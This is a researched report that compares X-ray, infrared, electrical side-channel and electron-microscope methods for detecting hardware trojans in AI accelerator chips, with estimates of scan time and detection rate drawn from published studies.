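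Wirtensohn and colleagues scanned a pillar of elephant ivory with an X-ray set-up they describe as the fastest of its kind. The faster of their two continuous scans covered a cube 169 micrometres wide at 335 nm resolution in 72 minutes, and the other covered a 130-micrometre cube at 271 nm in 3 hours 41 minutes. A chip would need a different scanning geometry because it is flat, and at these resolutions a scan would show its coarse upper wiring but blur everything near the transistors.

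### From a small field to a whole die

The simplest estimate of the time needed to scan an 800 mm² die like Rubin's extrapolates from the 2019 fine scan. If each field is a square 40 micrometres wide, the die contains 500,000 fields, which at 60 hours each would take 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years. The actual field was a circle of that width, which raises the estimate to about 4,400 years, even ignoring the overlap needed to cover the die with circles.

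The table applies the same calculation to the other scans, with some generous assumptions: that the 7 nm chip's circuits are 4 micrometres thick, that NIST's six layers would be enough, and that a flat chip would scan as quickly as ivory.

| Scan | Resolution | Region covered | Time taken | 800 mm² die at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 overview, 16 nm chip | 500 nm | Square 0.3 mm wide | 30 hours | 30 years |
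| 2019 fine scan, 16 nm chip | 19 nm | Circle 40 µm wide | 60 hours | 4,400 years |
| 2024 burst scan, 7 nm chip | 4 nm | About 130 µm³ | 40 hours | 110,000 years |
| 2026 tabletop scan, 130 nm chip | 75–80 nm | About 1,200 µm³ | 10 hours | 2,500 years |
| 2026 near-field scan, ivory | 335 nm | Cube 169 µm wide | 72 minutes | 4 years |

Nobody proposes to inspect dies at these rates, and the team has long expected to image much faster. In 2017, Physics World's *Researchers see inside integrated circuits at high resolution* reported that the instrument could image a 5-micrometre square in just under a minute and should soon be able to image a square 0.5 mm wide, 10,000 times the area, in the same time. Holler and colleagues break this 10,000-fold gain down into a factor of 100 from brighter synchrotrons, 10 from a broader band of X-ray energies, and 10 from replacing the lens with more efficient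 curved mirrors.

A 10,000-fold gain would cut 3,400 years to about four months, so one beamline working without a break could inspect three dies a year. This assumes that the rest of the instrument can work as fast as the beam allows. The 2019 fine scan recorded about 1.4 million diffraction patterns, an average of six to seven per second. At 10,000 times the speed, the instrument would have to record about 64,000 patterns per second and determine the chip's position to within a few nanometres for each of them.

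Holler and colleagues forecast much slower scanning with the brighter beam than this scaling suggests. They predict that it would allow a scan of one square millimetre at 50 nm in less than 30 hours. At that rate, an 800 mm² die would take up to 2.7 years, even at this coarser resolution. The forecast seems to be based on the overview scan, which recorded about 190 times fewer voxels per hour than the fine scan. That would make four months the time needed if everything ran as efficiently as the fine scan did.

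A resolution of 19 nm would also be too coarse for the newest chips. Levi and Aeppli say that distinguishing the finest wiring now in development will require a resolution below 10 nm. Under the fourth-power law, going from 19 to 10 nm multiplies the exposure by about 13, so four months becomes more than four years. The team's microscope can scan at most 1.2 by 1.2 cm, so a square die of 800 mm², which is more than 2.8 cm wide, would need a new instrument.

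Some of the expected improvements are arriving. Physics Today reports that the upgrade of the Swiss Light Source could in theory shorten the 40-hour burst scan to one hour. At that rate, an 800 mm² die would still take about 2,800 years at 4 nm. *Sub-8-nm resolution AKB-mirror-based hard X-ray ptychography via generalized Wirtinger projections* (2026) describes images made at HEPS, a new synchrotron in Beijing, using curved mirrors, the kind of optics expected to provide one of the forecast's tenfold gains. The resolution was better than 8 nm, at a photon energy high enough to penetrate silicon well. But the sample was a test chart with a pattern of narrowing spokes, so the result gives little indication of how quickly the same beam could separate the layers of a chip.

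An inspector might save more time by scanning in two dimensions instead of three. Holler and colleagues describe an early two-dimensional scan of a 110 nm chip that covered 500 by 290 micrometres at 40 nm in 70 minutes. At that rate, an 800 mm² die would take about nine months, or about three days with a beam 100 times as bright. Under the fourth-power law, scanning the die at 10 nm would take nearly two years even with the brighter beam.

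A flat image superimposes all the layers, so an inspector can't examine them one at a time. This matters less if the inspector can compare the scan with a prediction from the layout file. The researchers aligned their flat image with the chip's design file to identify parts of the circuit. It is unclear whether this kind of comparison would reveal a swapped cell under more than a dozen layers of wiring, but it seems a more realistic way to check a whole die than a full three-dimensional image.

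### Can an inspector zoom in on the trojan?

Levi and Aeppli made the most confident claim for X-ray inspection in 2022, when they wrote that as access to the technique grows, "no flaw, failure, or fiendish trick will be able to hide". They also wrote that mapping the entire wiring of an advanced processor already took "more than a day". This is hard to reconcile with the scan times in the same article, where 30 hours covered less than a tenth of a square millimetre at 500 nm. Two years later, USC Viterbi quoted Levi as saying he saw "no real barrier" to imaging chips below 1 nm as a commercial service, given a few upgrades and more X-rays.

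Yet Levi and Aeppli accept that scanning a whole chip at the highest resolution would be impractical, and recommend zooming in on an area of interest. In a 2025 paper with Aidukas and colleagues, they state the limitation more explicitly, writing that X-ray imaging lacks the throughput for large-scale chip inspection. The claims are compatible if the first concerns what an inspector can see at a chosen spot and the second concerns how many spots the inspector can examine. This kind of inspection can miss a trojan that lies outside the areas examined.

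Zooming in works well when the inspector already has a clue about where to look. An engineer investigating a failed chip often has one, because a particular function has stopped working. A security inspector might have one if an electrical test points to part of the chip, or if only a few circuits are worth attacking, such as the block that stores secret keys. If the sensitive circuits occupy one square millimetre, a fine scan of them would take about four years at the 2019 rate. The hoped-for 10,000-fold gain from better synchrotrons would cut that to about four hours, which could make such checks routine.

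With no clue about where to look, the inspector would have to find the suspect region in the overview scan. A large added block would probably stand out. Huang's hypothetical trojan of 100 cells would be harder to find. At Rubin's average density, its 3,000 transistors would fit in a square about 4 micrometres wide, or eight voxels by eight in an overview at 500 nm. An inspector might notice such a patch in an area that should be empty, but in dense logic it would look much like its surroundings. A single swapped cell would usually be smaller than one voxel.

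The overview is also slow, and at the 2019 rate it would take 30 years for an 800 mm² die. Levi and Aeppli forecast that a brighter source would let them survey a square centimetre at 250 nm in under 30 hours, or the whole die in about ten days. Choosing fields at random can't replace the overview, because a week of imaging covers fewer than three of the 500,000 fields at the 2019 rate and about 6% of them at 10,000 times that rate.

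In *Three-Dimensional Chip Imaging* (Woo, 2020), Jason Abt of TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to study them, says that leaving the sample intact matters most when samples are rare, such as a handful of specially made chips that someone wants to check for trojans. A few small, valuable chips might justify months at a synchrotron, though Junjing Deng of Argonne National Laboratory pointed out that the dozen or so suitable machines are not always accessible. The owner of a large AI cluster, however, has thousands of interchangeable chips and very little time to examine each one.

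### How non-destructive is the scan?

A buyer needs the chip to work after the scan, and the pillars from 2017 and 2024 could not. The 2019 chip kept its circuits but had lost its packaging and most of its silicon.

Just removing a die from an AI accelerator's package could ruin the chip. Rubin's compute dies share a package with stacks of memory, and taking one out would mean undoing the tiny joints that connect it to everything else. If the die stayed in place, the X-ray beam would pass through more material, including the neighbouring dies when the beam comes in at a slant. An inspector could avoid both problems by scanning dies before packaging, but the packaging plant would then handle them after the check.

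Deng, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Nanoscale x-ray imaging of circuit features without wafer etching*, note that a chip thinned over a large area is fragile and sheds heat poorly when it runs. They set out to show that thinning is unnecessary. Using 10 keV X-rays, which penetrate about four times as far into silicon as the beam in the 2019 experiment, they imaged a 65 nm chip through its full 300 micrometres of silicon. Scratches on the back of the chip left stripes across the image, so they polished off 60 micrometres and imaged the chip again. The second image was clear, and the remaining 240 micrometres left the chip sturdy and able to conduct heat.

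They estimated their resolution at better than 20 nm, based partly on a second experiment with a memory chip. Their images were two-dimensional, and they expected a three-dimensional scan to need substantial computing to handle the limited depth of field. But their result removes one objection to X-ray inspection, because it shows that a chip can keep nearly all of its silicon if the beam has enough energy.

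The radiation is harder to avoid. Deng and colleagues hoped that a chip could be tested electrically after imaging, but they reported no such tests. They used an exposure of 2,600 photons per square nanometre. Silicon absorbs about 63% of a 10 keV beam in its first 130 micrometres, so the dose at the surface where the beam enters is about 14 million grays. Transistors on the far side of a 240-micrometre chip would receive about 2 million grays, because the silicon in front of them absorbs most of the beam. Both figures are rough and cover only a single flat view, but even the lower one is about 800 times the highest dose in the experiment that progressively impaired a 22 nm transistor.

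Some chips tolerate modest doses well. *Response of a Commercial 0.25 um Thin-Film Silicon-on-Sapphire CMOS Technology* (2022) reports that 10 keV X-rays shifted the voltage at which transistors switch on by less than 0.17 volts. The shift stopped growing within 10 grays, and the paper describes the technology as stable up to 1,000 grays. But the process is old and unusual because it builds transistors on sapphire. The lower dose estimate for the unthinned chip is also about 2,000 times higher than 1,000 grays.

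The damage also depends on how quickly the X-rays are delivered. *Dose rate dependence of TID damage to 65 nm CMOS transistors* (2024) compared the damage from fast and slow exposures in chips for ATLAS, a particle detector at CERN. The study's main X-ray tube could deliver at most 40,000 grays per hour, so a dose of 2 million grays would take 50 hours. A focused synchrotron beam delivers that dose to each point in around a second or less. Ordinary radiation tests therefore don't reliably predict the damage from a scan, and could overestimate or underestimate it. A chip might also survive a scan with slightly slower or leakier transistors, which would be tolerable in some products but a problem in an accelerator chip that has to run at full speed.

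Holler and colleagues say that higher doses may cause small deformations in the structure, which their software can correct, and that a whole chip is considerably more stable under the beam than an isolated pillar. A correctable deformation matters little to someone studying how a chip was made, but it gives anyone who wants to use the chip again another reason to measure its electrical behaviour before and after the scan. If the chip fails that test, it has been sacrificed, as it would be in delayering, though the inspector can still go back and look at the same circuits again.

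## Infrared inspection and electrical tests of chips that stay in use

Infrared imaging and electrical tests avoid the radiation damage of an X-ray scan, and an inspector can use both on a chip already on its circuit board. But infrared images are too coarse to show the transistors, and electrical tests record only what the chip does, how fast it runs and how much power it draws.

### Looking through the back of the chip

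Many modern chips sit face down on their circuit boards, with the back of the silicon facing up. IRIS (Infra-Red, In Situ) is Huang's method of photographing the circuit through the silicon. He lights the chip at a wavelength near 1,050 nm, and a camera records the reflection from the lowest layer of metal, just beyond the transistors. The wavelength is a compromise, because silicon absorbs more light at shorter wavelengths and ordinary camera sensors are less sensitive at longer ones. At 1,000 nm, about a tenth of the light gets through 0.3 mm of silicon, and the sensor has about a tenth of its peak sensitivity. The image is therefore about 100 times fainter than one in visible light, but a stronger lamp and an exposure of several seconds make up for this.

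Infrared inspection equipment is cheap. bunnie Huang converted a $180 inspection camera by removing the filter that blocks infrared light, and an automated machine costs about €5,000, according to his 2024 slides. The machine takes seconds per square millimetre, according to bunniestudios' *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*. Even at 100 seconds per square millimetre, it would cover an 800 mm² die in less than a day, while X-ray scanning at the speeds published so far would take years.

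The detail visible in the image depends on the process node. On a 130 nm chip, each logic gate appears as a separate blob, so an inspector could count them. On a 22 nm chip, a gate may cover only a few pixels. Huang estimates that he could still rule out hidden additions larger than a couple of dozen flip-flops, which are circuits that store one bit each. At the most advanced nodes, he expects to detect additions reliably only if they contain hundreds of gates. These are one engineer's estimates, and in 2024 he was still training software to count the gates.

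Memory is easier to check because it forms large, regular blocks. Huang's *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (bunniestudios, 2026) examines the Baochip-1x, a 22 nm chip in a package designed for infrared inspection. An attacker could add a few kilobytes of memory without changing the size of the die and hide them from software behind a secret access code. An infrared image would expose the extra block, because even the smallest memory block is far larger than the finest detail the image can show. An insider at the foundry might instead add one row to an existing block, which would provide a few dozen hidden bytes at most. Huang calls the chance of seeing that row a "coin toss", though he thinks detection is probable at 22 nm.

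IRIS misses any change that leaves the lowest metal layer looking the same. For example, Huang says an edit to the middle wiring layers can change what a circuit does without adding a gate. He also warns that an attacker with full control of the layout might change the types of gates while keeping their number and arrangement the same. He adds that changes to the impurities in transistors would not show up either.

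### What blocks the view in an AI accelerator

The method needs the chip's silicon back to be free of paint, film and plastic, and preferably polished. The silicon must also be lightly doped, meaning it contains few added impurities, because heavily doped silicon scatters too much light. bunnie lists TSMC-style silicon as suitable and Intel's as unsuitable, so accelerators made by TSMC, such as the H100, should meet the doping requirement.

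Cooling hardware is a bigger obstacle. Accelerators run hot, so a metal heat spreader or cold plate normally covers the dies. Infrared light does not pass through metal, so the inspector has to remove the cover and refit it without damaging the package. Stacked dies are even harder to inspect, because the top die's wiring blocks the view of the dies beneath it. In a stack of twelve memory dies like those in Rubin's package, the inspector would see only the top one at best.

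Some of the newest manufacturing processes also move the power wiring to the back of the die, where it lies between the camera and the transistors. In a reply to a reader on bunniestudios, Huang wrote that IRIS cannot inspect such chips and that, apart from X-ray ptychography, he knew of no reliable way to check whether the most advanced chips had been built correctly. He suggests keeping secret keys and bulk encryption on a separate chip, made on an older node that users can inspect. That would protect the keys, but it would not help the owner of an accelerator find out what else the accelerator does.

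### Functional tests and rare triggers

In functional testing, an inspector feeds inputs to the chip and compares its outputs with the correct answers, without needing to see the silicon. This works well for finding manufacturing defects, which nobody has tried to hide. But a chip with a dormant trojan gives the right answers until some rare condition activates the trojan's trigger, which sets off the payload, the part that does the harm. Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, judge that standard acceptance tests offer negligible protection against changes that preserve normal behaviour.

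Suppose a trigger responds to a single 64-bit value, one of 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) possibilities. A tester who tried a billion values per second would need 585 years to try them all, and a full day of testing would have about one chance in 213,000 of finding the right one. The same tester could try every value for a 32-bit trigger in about four seconds. Testing 1,000 chips at once would cut the 585 years to seven months, but only if the tester knew which 64 signals to vary. The trigger could also require several values in a particular order.

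Ngo, Exurville and colleagues (2015), in *Hardware Trojan Detection by Delay and Electromagnetic Measurements*, built a trigger of this length, which stayed off until 64 signals inside an encryption circuit all equalled 1 at the same moment. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Controlled Circuit Aging* (2020) notes that researchers have developed ways to generate inputs that are more likely to set off rare triggers. Even a thousandfold improvement, however, would leave months of testing for a 64-bit value. A tester who found the trigger would still miss some payloads. Nguyen, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Creating a Backscattering Side Channel to Enable Detection of Dormant Hardware Trojans*, point out that a payload may leak information through the chip's power consumption, or wear the chip out early, without changing any output.

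Manufacturers have better access to a chip's internal signals than its buyers do. Almost every chip contains scan chains, which are extra wiring that links its registers (the circuits that hold values between steps). A tester can load a pattern into the registers, let the logic run for one step, and read out the result. The tester can therefore set internal signals directly, but a trigger that reads 64 registers still has 2⁶⁴ possible combinations. Few buyers can run these tests. Manufacturers keep the test patterns secret and often permanently disable the chains after the factory test, partly because an attacker could use the chains to read the chip's contents.

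### Can self-tests cover what the camera misses?

Huang proposes combining scan chains or similar self-tests with infrared images. A self-test is unreliable by itself, because whoever altered the chip could add a copy of the original logic and switch to it whenever a test begins. But the copy and the switch require extra gates, and infrared imaging limits how many can be added without detection. If even the smallest circuit that could fake the test needs more extra gates than could go undetected in an image, a chip that passes both checks cannot contain such a circuit.

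A sharper image lowers H, and a more demanding test raises F. Huang suggests a test that mixes values from normal operation into a checksum, so that a fake would need to store its own copy of those values. By his rough calculation, a few bits of stored state would be enough to detect at 28 nm, because the extra circuitry would occupy several square micrometres and change how that spot reflects light. This assumes the extra gates sit close together. Gates scattered across the chip might go unnoticed, so he would add timing measurements, which make scattering harder because signals take longer to travel between distant gates.

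The reasoning is sound for trojans that have to fake the test results, but a trojan with a rare enough trigger doesn't have to. The test patterns would almost certainly never set off a 64-bit trigger, so the chip would give correct results and pass. Recognising one 64-bit value takes only about 21 four-input gates, which need less room than the couple of dozen flip-flops that Huang might miss at 22 nm. With a small payload, such a trojan could pass both the imaging and the electrical test. It would fit easily at the most advanced nodes, where he might miss hundreds of gates. Combining the two checks works much better at 130 nm, because the inspector could hope to see the trigger itself. Huang accepts that neither the imaging nor the test patterns are certain to catch a trojan, and he hopes that formal proofs will eventually rule out escapes.

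An attacker may not need to add any gates, because commercial designs often include spare ones that engineers can connect late in development to fix a bug. An attacker at the foundry could connect them for other purposes. Huang points out on bunniestudios that other researchers have already found this can be remedied by wiring every spare gate into the scan chain, so that a test shows when someone has used one.

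A self-test can even pass an altered circuit without any trickery during the test. Built-in self-tests usually compress the circuit's responses into a short signature and compare it with the expected one. An altered circuit has up to about one chance in 2ⁿ of producing the expected n-bit signature anyway. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues, 2015) explains how attackers can exploit this. If the test patterns are fixed, attackers can simulate different alterations until one gives the expected signature. For a typical 32-bit signature, this takes about two billion attempts on average, which is feasible. In an earlier demonstration that the paper describes, researchers weakened a random number generator in this way by changing only the impurities in some of its transistors. The alteration added no gates,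 so F was zero and an infrared image would not have revealed it.

Dubrova and colleagues propose choosing the test patterns only after the foundry has made the chips. The buyer or a trusted third party could program each chip with a secret key that determines the patterns, or a remote server could send new ones for every test. Attackers at the foundry then couldn't search for a match in advance. Huang wants vendors to share their test patterns with users, and this result suggests that the patterns should be new each time.

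These remedies require the designer to plan for inspection from the start. Huang expects to use IRIS mainly on small security chips at 22 or 28 nm, where such planning is practical.

### Electrical fingerprints

Even a dormant trojan draws some current, and its wiring can slow nearby signals. In side-channel analysis, an inspector looks for such effects in a chip's power consumption, timing or electromagnetic emissions. The inspector first measures several reference chips while they run the same task. The average and normal spread of the results form a statistical fingerprint of the design, and the inspector flags any chip whose measurements fall too far outside it.

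Ngo and colleagues tested timing fingerprints on an FPGA, a chip whose circuit researchers can rewrite. They loaded it with an encryption circuit and shortened the clock period in steps of 35 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) until errors appeared, which showed how long signals took to reach each output bit. Two dormant trojans changed some of these delays by up to 1,000 picoseconds, and both were easy to detect. But the clean and altered circuits ran on the same chip, so process variation could not hide the difference. Large chips also have millions of signal paths, as *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Controlled Circuit Aging* points out, so measuring every one is impractical.

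Their second experiment included process variation. They loaded the clean circuit and three altered versions onto each of eight 65 nm FPGAs and recorded the electromagnetic emissions. Averaging 1,000 recordings removed most of the measurement noise, leaving the differences between the chips themselves. They assumed that these differences follow a bell curve, and set the threshold for an alarm halfway between the clean and altered averages. The two error rates are then equal:

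| Size of trojan relative to the circuit | Altered chips missed | Clean chips flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 26% | 26% |
| 1.0% | 17% | 17% |
| 1.7% | 5% | 5% |

If μ is the shift that the trojan causes in the measurement and σ is the normal spread between chips (the standard deviation), the error rate is

½ − ½ erf(μ / (2√2 σ))

where erf is a standard function for calculating areas under a bell curve. Working backwards from the 17% error rate gives a shift of about 1.9σ for the 1% trojan.

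An error rate of 5% is still high for screening. If ten chips in a delivery of 10,000 contained the largest trojan, the inspector would expect to catch nine or ten of them and flag about 500 clean chips. Under the same model, raising the threshold until only one clean chip in 1,000 failed would let 42% of the altered chips through. The estimates come from only eight chips, and Ngo and colleagues recommend repeating the work with many more.

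Nguyen and colleagues got better results by sending a 3 GHz radio signal at the chip and recording its reflection. Transistors reflect the signal differently when on than when off, so the pattern of the reflection depends on the circuit's activity. A dormant trojan changes this pattern, mainly because its trigger keeps responding to the signals it monitors. After training their method on one FPGA board, they tested it on nine others and detected the trojans in every measurement of an altered circuit, with no false alarms.

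A follow-up study, *A Novel Golden-Chip-Free Clustering Technique Using Backscattering Side Channel* (Nguyen, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2020), tested 100 boards without a reference chip. The researchers randomly loaded each board with a clean or altered circuit, and software grouped the boards by the strength of the reflected signal at multiples of the clock frequency. The software separated clean boards from altered ones without error for nine trojans in three circuits. It still made no errors when the researchers shrank one trojan's trigger to 0.19% of the original circuit, although the groups moved closer together as the trigger shrank. That trojan's payload stayed at about 1.6% of the circuit, but the team's earlier work suggests that a dormant payload contributes little to the signal.

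### Why a few gates disappear among billions

The 100-board experiment is good evidence that a trigger as large as 0.19% of a small circuit can be detected despite process variation. But one of Rubin's two compute dies has about 168 billion transistors, and 0.19% of that is about 320 million. Huang's hypothetical 100-cell trojan would have 3,000 transistors, about 100,000 times fewer.

Based on Ngo and colleagues' figures, a 3,000-transistor trojan on a Rubin die would move the measurement by about three millionths of σ if the shift is proportional to the trojan's share of the circuit. The error rate would be within a ten-thousandth of a percentage point of 50%, so measuring the chip would be no better than guessing. Repeating the measurement would not help, because averaging removes instrument noise but not permanent differences between chips.

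Other estimates support this. In *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting*, Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues (2007) detected simulated trojans that were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the main circuit. On a Rubin die, trojans of that relative size would have 17 million to 170 million transistors. Agrawal and colleagues expected that finding smaller trojans in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require changes to the design process. According to bunniestudios, even a few kilobytes of memory hidden in the much smaller Baochip-1x would affect power consumption no more than ordinary manufacturing tolerances do. At six transistors per bit, 4 kilobytes takes about 200,000 transistors. Newer analysis software has not removed the problem, and *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations* (2026) still lists process variation among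 the things that can mask a trojan.

An inspector could improve the odds by testing a small part of the chip at a time. For 3,000 transistors to make up at least 0.19% of the part being tested, that part could have no more than about 1.6 million transistors. A Rubin die would then need more than 100,000 separate tests, and its designers would have to provide a way to run each part while the rest stayed inactive.

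*Variability aware Golden Reference Free methodology for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2022) notes that another way to reduce the effect of process variation is to compare parts of the same chip with one another, which is known as self-referencing. AI accelerators seem well suited to this because they contain many copies of the same processor block. However, self-referencing would miss a trojan that the foundry had put in every copy, and blocks on the same die also vary slightly.

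### Profiles taken from destroyed chips

Nguyen and colleagues concede that trusted reference chips are often unavailable, and *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026) describes many detection methods as impractical without them.

Agrawal and colleagues proposed a way to create the references. The inspector records the power consumption, emissions or other signals of a few chips from a batch. A laboratory then takes those chips apart layer by layer, which destroys them, and checks that they contain the intended circuit. If they do, their recorded signals can serve as the reference for the rest of the batch. The inspector has to record the signals first because nobody can measure a chip's electrical behaviour after it has been taken apart.

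The scheme assumes that an altered chip's profile differs from the reference profiles by more than clean chips differ from one another. This is reasonable for a large added block but fails for a few gates in an AI accelerator. Process variation hides so small a difference, and the altered chip would pass because its profile matched that of a clean chip the laboratory had destroyed. The scheme works better against a foundry that alters every chip, since the destroyed chips would also contain the altered circuit, but the laboratory still has to examine the whole die closely enough to find it.

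In their 2020 paper, Nguyen and colleagues propose reversing the order of selection by sorting the whole delivery into groups with similar profiles before taking apart one chip from each group. If the 100 boards in their experiment had been an unknown delivery with one kind of trojan, the inspector would have needed to destroy only two. This makes the laboratory much more likely to examine an altered chip when only a few are present, but only if the trojan is large enough for the altered chips to form their own group.

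AI accelerators would be harder to sort, because clean copies of the same model can have different processor blocks switched off, which gives them different profiles. The inspector would have to compare the chips block by block or rely on the manufacturer to say which blocks are off in each one.

Fingerprinting may be more useful for deciding which chips to examine closely than for declaring chips clean. Thummala and colleagues propose this role for their method, which trains a neural network on power measurements from normal microcontrollers (small, simple processors) and flags chips whose measurements deviate. Inspectors would then clear a device, quarantine it or send it to a laboratory. An alarm would justify taking a particular chip apart, but a chip with a trojan too small to raise an alarm would remain in service.

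## Electron microscope experiments on chips that are destroyed

A scanning electron microscope forms its image from electrons that come back out of the chip, so it shows only what lies at or near the surface. Some of these electrons have bounced off atoms inside the chip. Heavy atoms send back more of them than light atoms, so metal looks bright against the insulation around it. Others are slow electrons that the beam has knocked loose, which escape only from the top few nanometres and so reveal the shape of the surface. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK*, a survey of 187 papers on recovering circuits from hardware, that laboratories prefer the bounced electrons for imaging wires and use the slow ones for transistor gates. A more energetic beam can show a layer or two below the surface, but not a dozen, so the inspector has to strip away layers of the chip to see the rest.

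### Stripping the chip

A laboratory first removes the chip's package. Most packages are plastic, and the laboratory dissolves them with acid. An AI accelerator is more likely to have several dies under one metal lid, which a milling machine can cut away. The laboratory then often slices one chip straight down through all its layers. The cut edge shows the thickness and material of each layer, which the laboratory needs to know before it can remove the layers evenly from another copy of the chip.

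Working from the front, the laboratory removes the top layer, images the one below, and repeats this down to the transistors. It can dissolve each layer with chemicals, polish it off, or wear it away with a beam of ions. The surface has to stay flat, because otherwise a single image shows parts of two layers. Stopping too late damages the layer underneath. The laboratory must also resolve any doubtful spot in a layer before removing that layer, because it can't image it again afterward. Karadağ and colleagues note that perfect results require several copies of the chip, partly because preparation mistakes are irreversible.

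Working from the back is quicker. The laboratory grinds and etches away the silicon until it reaches the underside of the transistor layer. Each type of standard cell has its own pattern of vias, which show up as bright dots, so one image of this layer is usually enough to identify the cells and their positions. The image does not show the wiring above, so an inspector who relied on it alone would miss an edit to the wiring masks.

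### From image tiles to individual cells

A microscope cannot capture a whole layer in one image at this level of detail, so it records a grid of small tiles. *CRESS* (2026), a study of attacks based on hardware reverse engineering, puts the number of tiles at up to 1,000. Neighbouring tiles overlap, and software shifts them until the shared strips match. Small errors build up across the grid, so better programs adjust many tiles together. If the laboratory has imaged several layers, the software also has to line them up, using landmarks that adjacent layers share.

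The inspector can then try to rebuild the netlist by recognising every cell and tracing every wire. If the inspector has the layout file, it is easier to look up what should be at each position and check whether it is there.

### Forty changes on four chips

In their 2023 study *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested how well the easier option works. Thorben Moos had designed several chips for his doctorate and sent them out for manufacture, so the group had both the silicon and the layout files. The experiment used four of these chips, from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm nodes.

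Because nobody could add a trojan to a finished chip, Moos altered the layout files so that they no longer matched the silicon, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023). He made ten changes per chip at random positions. Four imitated added cells by showing only filler (blank cells that pad the gaps between logic) where the chip had a working logic cell. The other six imitated replaced cells by showing a different type of cell from the one in the chip. A search that looks only for mismatches works the same way whether the file or the chip was changed. The searchers did not know where the changes were or exactly what to look for.

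The researchers milled each chip from the back, etched away the remaining silicon with choline hydroxide, and imaged the transistor layer. Their dataset, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, consists of tiles that overlap by 10%. Aligning the images with the layout was harder than the team expected, because a view from behind is a mirror image and stitching had distorted the picture into a slight trapezoid. The software therefore had to correct the perspective as well as the scale and rotation before it could cut out a separate picture of every cell.

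The software checked for added cells by looking for vias where the file showed filler. It checked for replaced cells by using one cell of each type as a template and comparing it with all the others that had the same label. Some types look so alike that comparing pictures was not enough, so the software also reduced each picture to a map of its vias and compared the maps.

| Node | Cells examined | Area | Imaging time | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms |
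|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.089 mm² | 34 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.848 mm² | 23 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.052 mm² | 53 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.962 mm² | 36 hours | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 |

The searchers found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells, and all three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. This is strong evidence that an inspector with a trustworthy layout file can find a single wrong cell without knowing where to look. No method that leaves a chip working has come close to this result.

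The result at 28 nm is harder to interpret because it comes from only six replaced cells. Finding three of six is compatible with a true detection rate from about 12% to 88%, at the 95% confidence level. Even finding all six would be compatible with a true rate as low as 54%. The drop at 28 nm could therefore be partly due to chance, although false alarms also rose sharply on that chip, which suggests that the software worked less well on it.

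Dust and debris caused 161 of the 517 false alarms. Puschner told the university that on the 28 nm chip, one speck of dust or a hair can cover a whole row of cells. The inspector then has no evidence about the cells underneath. The team hopes that clean rooms, microscopes built for imaging chips, and machine learning will improve the results. Better software already seems to help, since Dorschel and colleagues found all three missed cells when they reanalysed the same images in 2026.

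### Attacks that the experiment did not imitate

A real attacker would not choose replacement cells at random. Dorschel and colleagues point out that one replacement had a clearly different number of vias from the original cell, and that a knowledgeable attacker would look for a closer match. The detection rates in the table are therefore probably higher than they would be against a careful attacker.

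The search also took its templates from the chip under inspection instead of the layout, so the inspector doesn't need to predict how a cell will look under the microscope. But some cell types in the dataset appear only once on a chip, which leaves nothing to compare them with. If the template is an altered cell, the software will flag the unaltered ones. An inspector would probably notice this when a type has thousands of copies, but not when it has two.

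Puschner and colleagues also assume that the original layout is free of backdoors, so their search would not catch one added by a disloyal designer. The search also requires the layout file, which few buyers of AI accelerators could get. Even the public version of the dataset contains only simplified layouts.

### How long a whole die would take

Imaging 0.962 mm² of the 28 nm chip took about 36 hours. At that rate, one microscope would take about 30,000 hours, or 3.4 years, to image the transistor layer of an 800 mm² die like Rubin's once, without imaging the wiring. At the slower rate of the 40 nm chip, it would take 4.6 years. Both estimates are probably too low for a 3 nm die, whose smaller features need smaller pixels.

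Puschner and colleagues conclude that their method can scale to large chips if the images are good enough. That seems right for the software, which took about four hours on the 28 nm chip. A whole die would take the same computer about 140 days, but a laboratory could use more computers. False alarms are a bigger problem. At the 28 nm chip's rate per square millimetre, an 800 mm² die would produce about 300,000 of them. Unless the images improve, checking each one for a minute would take one person 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years.

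Imaging can go much faster than it did in this experiment. According to ZEISS's *Speed revolution*, a microscope with 91 electron beams covers a square centimetre in around six hours with 3.5 nm pixels. At that rate, one layer of an 800 mm² die would take 48 hours instead of 3.4 years. A newer 91-beam model from ZEISS records more than three terabytes per hour, about twice as much as the older one, which would cut the time to about a day. With 1 nm pixels, the size used in the trade-press example for the finest layer of a 14 nm chip, the older machine would need about 24 days for the same layer.

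These figures come from the manufacturer and cover only the recording of images, but they greatly weaken the objection that electron microscopy is too slow for a large die. *Speeding up Chip Layer Imaging with a Multi-Beam SEM* (2019) reports that preliminary tests of reverse engineering with such images succeeded. A well-equipped laboratory could plausibly image every layer of one accelerator in weeks or months. The time-consuming work is then preparing the layers and resolving the mismatches. The process destroys the chip, so the laboratory is left with only a record of it.

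### Dividing the work among copies

Baker and colleagues considered the delay because states that relied on inspected chips would want to learn of a trojan soon after delivery. They propose three ways of working in parallel, which an inspector could combine:

- **Across layers.** The laboratory strips each copy of the chip to a different layer, then images all the layers at the same time. A chip with 100 layers would use up 100 copies.
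- **Across samples.** Several copies show the same layer, so that the inspector can separate real features from noise without imaging one copy after another.
- **Within a layer.** Many beams scan one surface together, or the laboratory cuts the die into pieces for different microscopes.

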